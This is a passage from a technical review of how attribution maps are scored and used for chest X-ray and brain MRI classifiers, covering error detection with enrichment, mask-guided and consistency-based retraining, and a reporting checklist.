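If the chest region covers half of the image and contains 80% of the score, enrichment is 1.6. A uniform map has an enrichment of 1. Segmentation software outlines the chest region, so a hospital could compute enrichment for every new X-ray without annotators.

Chapagai and colleagues measured error detection on all findings that a model had called present. They calculated the area under the curve for separating correct calls from wrong ones, where 0.5 is chance. They compared enrichment with the model's confidence, measured as the distance between its output and the threshold for calling the finding present.

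| | NIH | Stanford | Hanoi |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays | 21,834 | 720 | 3,000 |
| Patients | 6,161 | 700 | Not identified |
| Source of labels | Software search of reports | Agreement of 3 or 5 radiologists | Agreement of 5 radiologists |
| Wrong calls, DenseNet-121 | 64% | 47% | 57% |
| Wrong calls, ViT-B/16 | 66% | 49% | 63% |
| Error detection from confidence, DenseNet-121 | 0.646 | 0.607 | 0.685 |
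| Error detection from enrichment, DenseNet-121 | 0.484 | 0.487 | 0.618 |
| Error detection from enrichment, ViT-B/16 | 0.524 | 0.536 | 0.522 |
| Change from adding enrichment, DenseNet-121 | +0.002 | −0.009 | −0.023 |
| Change from adding enrichment, ViT-B/16 | +0.000 | +0.005 | +0.002 |

Adding enrichment to an error detector did not meaningfully improve detection at any hospital (last two rows). Chapagai and colleagues fitted a detector on half of the NIH test patients, using the model's confidence and the agreement between its outputs on the X-ray and on a mirrored copy. They fitted a second detector that also used enrichment. The confidence intervals exclude a gain above 0.011.

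Enrichment made the detector worse for DenseNet-121 in Hanoi. In the NIH data, calls with more concentrated maps were slightly more often wrong at the same level of confidence, so enrichment received a negative weight in the detector. In Hanoi, these calls were more often right, so a hospital that had tuned its detector before installation would have flagged the wrong cases.

Refitting the detector on labelled cases from Hanoi corrected the sign but did not clearly improve the detection of wrong calls. Chapagai and colleagues attribute much of the reversal to the mix of findings. Within a single finding, enrichment was typically close to chance, with medians of 0.51 at the NIH and 0.53 in Hanoi. The overall figure can therefore change when a hospital sees a different mix of diseases, even if the maps for each disease stay equally uninformative.

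Chapagai and colleagues also used the pointing game to compare attribution maps with radiologists' outlines of 520 findings from Stanford. The map's peak fell inside the outline in 57.5% of cases for DenseNet-121 and 38.1% for ViT-B/16. When other radiologists marked the most representative point of each finding, it fell inside the outline in 88.8% of cases. The transformer's lower score may partly reflect a weak attribution method, because its Grad-CAM maps agreed poorly with its LIME and SHAP maps. But replacing Grad-CAM with either of those methods did not make the transformer's enrichment useful for detecting errors.

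DenseNet-121's structure helps explain the result. Its last step averages the feature maps and applies a linear layer, so the class activation map M contains exactly the evidence that makes up the class score z:

Σ M(i, j) = (number of cells) × (z − b)

Here b is a constant that the network learns for the class. The total of the map, including its negative values, therefore adds no information beyond the model's confidence. The location of the evidence does add information, but it was a poor guide to errors because false alarms for pneumonia, like correct calls, usually rest on something in the chest. The median enrichment was between 1.55 and 1.67 for both correct and wrong calls at all three sites.

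A mask of the specific finding might separate the cases better, but it can't be used for monitoring because a radiologist would first have to read the X-ray to draw it. The study also examined only one summary of each map and did not test how doctors respond to them. A doctor might notice a highlighted hospital tag that would not be apparent from a single number. Still, a plausible map should not increase trust in a prediction, since wrong predictions usually had plausible maps too.

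Localization scores may still help detect changed conditions. At Stanford, DenseNet-121's maps became less concentrated on the chest for five of six findings. But ViT-B/16's maps changed in both directions, so a change in the average is a reason to collect labelled cases but doesn't show that the model has become worse.

Chapagai and colleagues recommend using such cases to reset the thresholds. With the NIH threshold, DenseNet-121 detected only 0.8% of edema cases at Stanford, compared with 42.4% at the NIH, although it was still fairly good at ranking patients with edema above those without it. Confidence was also more useful than the maps for choosing which calls to trust. In Hanoi, keeping the more confident half of DenseNet-121's calls reduced the share of wrong calls from 56.6% to 42.1%, while keeping the half with the highest enrichment reduced it to 50.3%.

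### Retraining with a mask

If ablation confirms that a classifier relies on the wrong region, the developer can retrain it with a penalty for attribution outside the mask. Faruqui and Dubey do this for 14 abnormalities in chest X-rays. The network minimises a sum of two losses:

Total loss = classification loss + α × explanation loss

The classification loss measures errors in the predicted labels, and α sets the strength of the guidance. For one abnormality in one X-ray, the explanation loss is:

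1 − (Σ Gᵢ × Mᵢ) / (Σ Gᵢ)

Gᵢ is the scaled Grad-CAM score of cell i, with scores below 0.5 set to zero. Mᵢ is 1 inside the boxes for that abnormality and 0 elsewhere. The fraction is therefore the mass precision of the strongest part of the map.

Suppose four cells have scores of 1.0, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5, and only the first two lie inside the box. Mass precision is 1.8/3.0 = 0.60, so the loss is 0.40. If training lowers the third score below 0.5, that cell no longer counts and the loss falls to 1 − 1.8/2.3 = 0.22. The loss can be low even if the map covers only part of the box.

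Each abnormality has its own map and mask. If a patient has an enlarged heart and fluid around the lung, highlighting the heart does not raise the fluid map's score. Faruqui and Dubey average the losses within each abnormality before averaging across abnormalities, so common abnormalities do not dominate the overall loss.

Training changes the network's weights to lower the total loss. Because Grad-CAM already uses gradients, this requires gradients of gradients. Faruqui and Dubey calculate these for EfficientNet-B1. For the three transformers, they instead treat Grad-CAM's channel weights as constants, so the explanation loss changes only the features.

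Training used 12,000 X-rays from the Hanoi collection, and testing used 1,500. Because 1,060 of the test images show none of the 14 abnormalities, a network can be right on most of them by predicting no abnormalities. The table therefore gives F1 for the predicted labels instead of accuracy.

| Network | Mass precision, no guidance | Mass precision, full guidance | Label F1, no guidance | Label F1, full guidance |
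|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B1 | 0.140 | 0.625 | 0.690 | 0.692 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.052 | 0.551 | 0.617 | 0.654 |
| ViT-B/32 | 0.060 | 0.403 | 0.632 | 0.618 |
| Swin-B | 0.095 | 0.570 | 0.683 | 0.699 |

Mass precision rose by between 0.34 and 0.50, while F1 changed by less than 0.04 and fell for one network. Faruqui and Dubey trained each version only once, so random variation between training runs could explain the differences in F1, but the increases in mass precision are too large and consistent for that.

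The test X-rays came from the same collection as the training X-rays, so a shortcut that works in this collection would help the unguided network on both sets. The test therefore cannot show the main expected benefit of guidance, which is better performance where the shortcut is missing.

### Retraining without a mask

Masks are expensive, so some training methods try to improve the maps without them. In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) tested one such method on a ResNet-50 that had to distinguish three types of tumour in 3,064 brain MRI images from 233 patients.

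The method rewards consistency. If an image is flipped or cropped, its Grad-CAM map should change in the same way. For each image i in a training batch, the loss is:

−ln [exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ/τ)]

To get sᵢⱼ, the software applies image i's transformation to the map of the original image and measures how similar the result is to the map of the transformed image j. The loss is low when an image's two maps resemble each other more than they resemble the maps of other images. The constant τ controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss. Akter and colleagues used the tumour outlines only for scoring.

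They also measured faithfulness in three ways. Deletion works like the patch-removal test on breast MRI scans, but removes pixels instead of patches. Insertion starts from a baseline image and restores the highest-scoring pixels first. IROF (Iterative Removal of Features) removes whole regions in order of their average score. The table gives the average and standard deviation over five splits of the patients.

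| Measure | Better | Without consistency loss | With consistency loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Higher | 93.6% ± 1.9 | 94.9% ± 1.6 |
| Pointing game | Higher | 27.2% ± 3.8 | 36.0% ± 4.0 |
| Mass precision | Higher | 11.2% ± 1.6 | 18.0% ± 2.7 |
| Insertion | Higher | 0.73 ± 0.06 | 0.78 ± 0.07 |
| Deletion | Lower | 0.36 ± 0.07 | 0.41 ± 0.07 |
| IROF | Higher | 0.57 ± 0.04 | 0.57 ± 0.07 |

Both localization scores improved, but the faithfulness scores were mixed, as insertion improved, deletion got worse and IROF stayed the same. Akter and colleagues conclude that better localization is not evidence of a general gain in faithfulness. The results also do not show that faithfulness stayed the same, because the differences in insertion and deletion are smaller than the variation between splits and all runs used one random seed.

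Deletion scores are also hard to compare between two networks. A network that copes better with missing pixels keeps its confidence for longer, which raises its deletion score even if its map is equally accurate. Removing pixels from the images in random order and comparing each network's deletion curve with its own random baseline would help separate map quality from robustness to missing pixels.

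The dataset gives another reason for caution. Akter and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a classifier can predict the tumour type from information outside the tumour, such as the position of the brain slice. For pituitary tumours, the network with the consistency loss was 94.3% accurate, but only 5.1% of the score in its Grad-CAM map lay on the tumour. The network may rely on slice position, or the map may misrepresent which regions it uses. Comparing the effect of removing the tumour with that of removing a control region of the same size would help to distinguish these explanations.

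### Why a training target is weaker evidence

After guided training, high mass precision is weaker evidence that the model uses the marked region. Training can lower the explanation loss by changing what the model relies on, but it can also do so by changing the map while the model relies on the same information as before.

After guided training, a classifier can still rely on the background even though Grad-CAM highlights the object, because a cell in a late layer combines information from a large part of the image. Suppose a boat classifier relies on water. After training, the cells over the boat could carry information about the surrounding water, and Grad-CAM would highlight the boat. Mass precision would be high on new images too, so measuring it on held-out images would not reveal the problem.

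A different attribution method is a somewhat better check, but it may share the same weakness, especially if it also uses late-layer features or gradients. Stronger checks measure the model's output without using a map:

- **Ablation of the mask region:** Replacing the boat should change the output more than before, relative to a control region of equal area. The fill should not be one that the network saw during training.
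- **Changed backgrounds:** The loss of accuracy between same-class and random-class backgrounds should shrink.
- **New sources:** Accuracy should improve on images from another hospital or camera, particularly in groups where the shortcut is absent or misleading.
- **Planted evidence:** The developer can add a known shortcut to the training images, apply the guidance, and then move or remove the shortcut in the test images.

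As a control for the training, the developer can also train another network with boxes of the same size in the wrong places. If its accuracy improves just as much, the benefit comes from a general effect of the extra loss, not from the information in the masks. Each version needs several training runs because the changes in accuracy may be small.

A shift in a classifier's maps is better evidence that the model has changed if it follows a change in the training data than if it follows training with a loss that rewards particular maps. For example, Selvaraju and colleagues added female doctors and male nurses to their training pictures, without rewarding the network for any particular map, and its maps shifted from faces to coats and stethoscopes.

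### The case for guidance

Guidance can still improve a model, and evidence of the improvement should come from results that the training did not reward directly. In *Saliency-R1*, Gong, Hu and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model that answers questions about pictures. The model received separate rewards for correct answers, the right format and the mass precision of its attribution map against a box around the relevant part of the picture.

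The model scored 1.5% higher on average across nine benchmarks than a model with the same training but no reward for the map. Its mass precision also rose, from 25.3% to 30.1%. The benchmarks are better evidence because they measure answers, whereas Gong and colleagues calculated mass precision from the same map they had rewarded.

A version with only the map reward, and none for correct answers, averaged just 0.6% less than the full method. This suggests the boxes contain useful information about the task. The experiment doesn't show whether the model stopped relying on shortcuts, and the result may not apply to classifiers, which don't write out their reasoning.

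Guidance is most promising when a developer knows which shortcut the classifier uses, has reliable masks and cannot easily collect pictures without that shortcut. The risk to accuracy appears modest in these studies, and the small changes in F1 in the chest X-ray study are not a reason to reject guidance if its purpose is to improve results at other hospitals. The retrained model still needs the same approval tests as a new one.

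### A reporting checklist

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use feature attribution. Localization scores involve further choices about the mask and the comparison. The table lists what a report should include, with each item applied to the pathology benchmark.

| Item | What to report | Pathology benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Mask source | Who or what made the masks, what they include, and how people checked them | Boxes from an existing dataset; two pathologists checked them |
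| Extraction settings | Model version, target class or prompt, attribution method, layer, scaling, threshold and treatment of ties; for a search, the segmentation, fill and pruning | Attention from the words of the phrase, middle third of the layers, top 20% of pixels |
| All three measures | Precision, recall and divergence, with the type of divergence and its formula | Precision, recall and intersection over union; no divergence between the region or map and the box |
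| Chance level | The score of random, centred and shifted regions under the same procedure, with confidence intervals | None; random pixels would have a recall of 20% |
| Size and class breakdown | Scores for small, medium and large masks and for each class, with the number of images and of missing scores | Two test sets reported separately; no breakdown by box size or type of structure |
| Ablation result | The effect of replacing the evidence and a matched control, with at least two fills | Whole images replaced, on different questions; no replacement of the marked structure |
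| Claim made | The decision that the scores support, the model and images it covers, and whether the score was a training target | Accuracy alone does not show that a model uses the image; the wrong-image test supports this more directly than the overlap scores |
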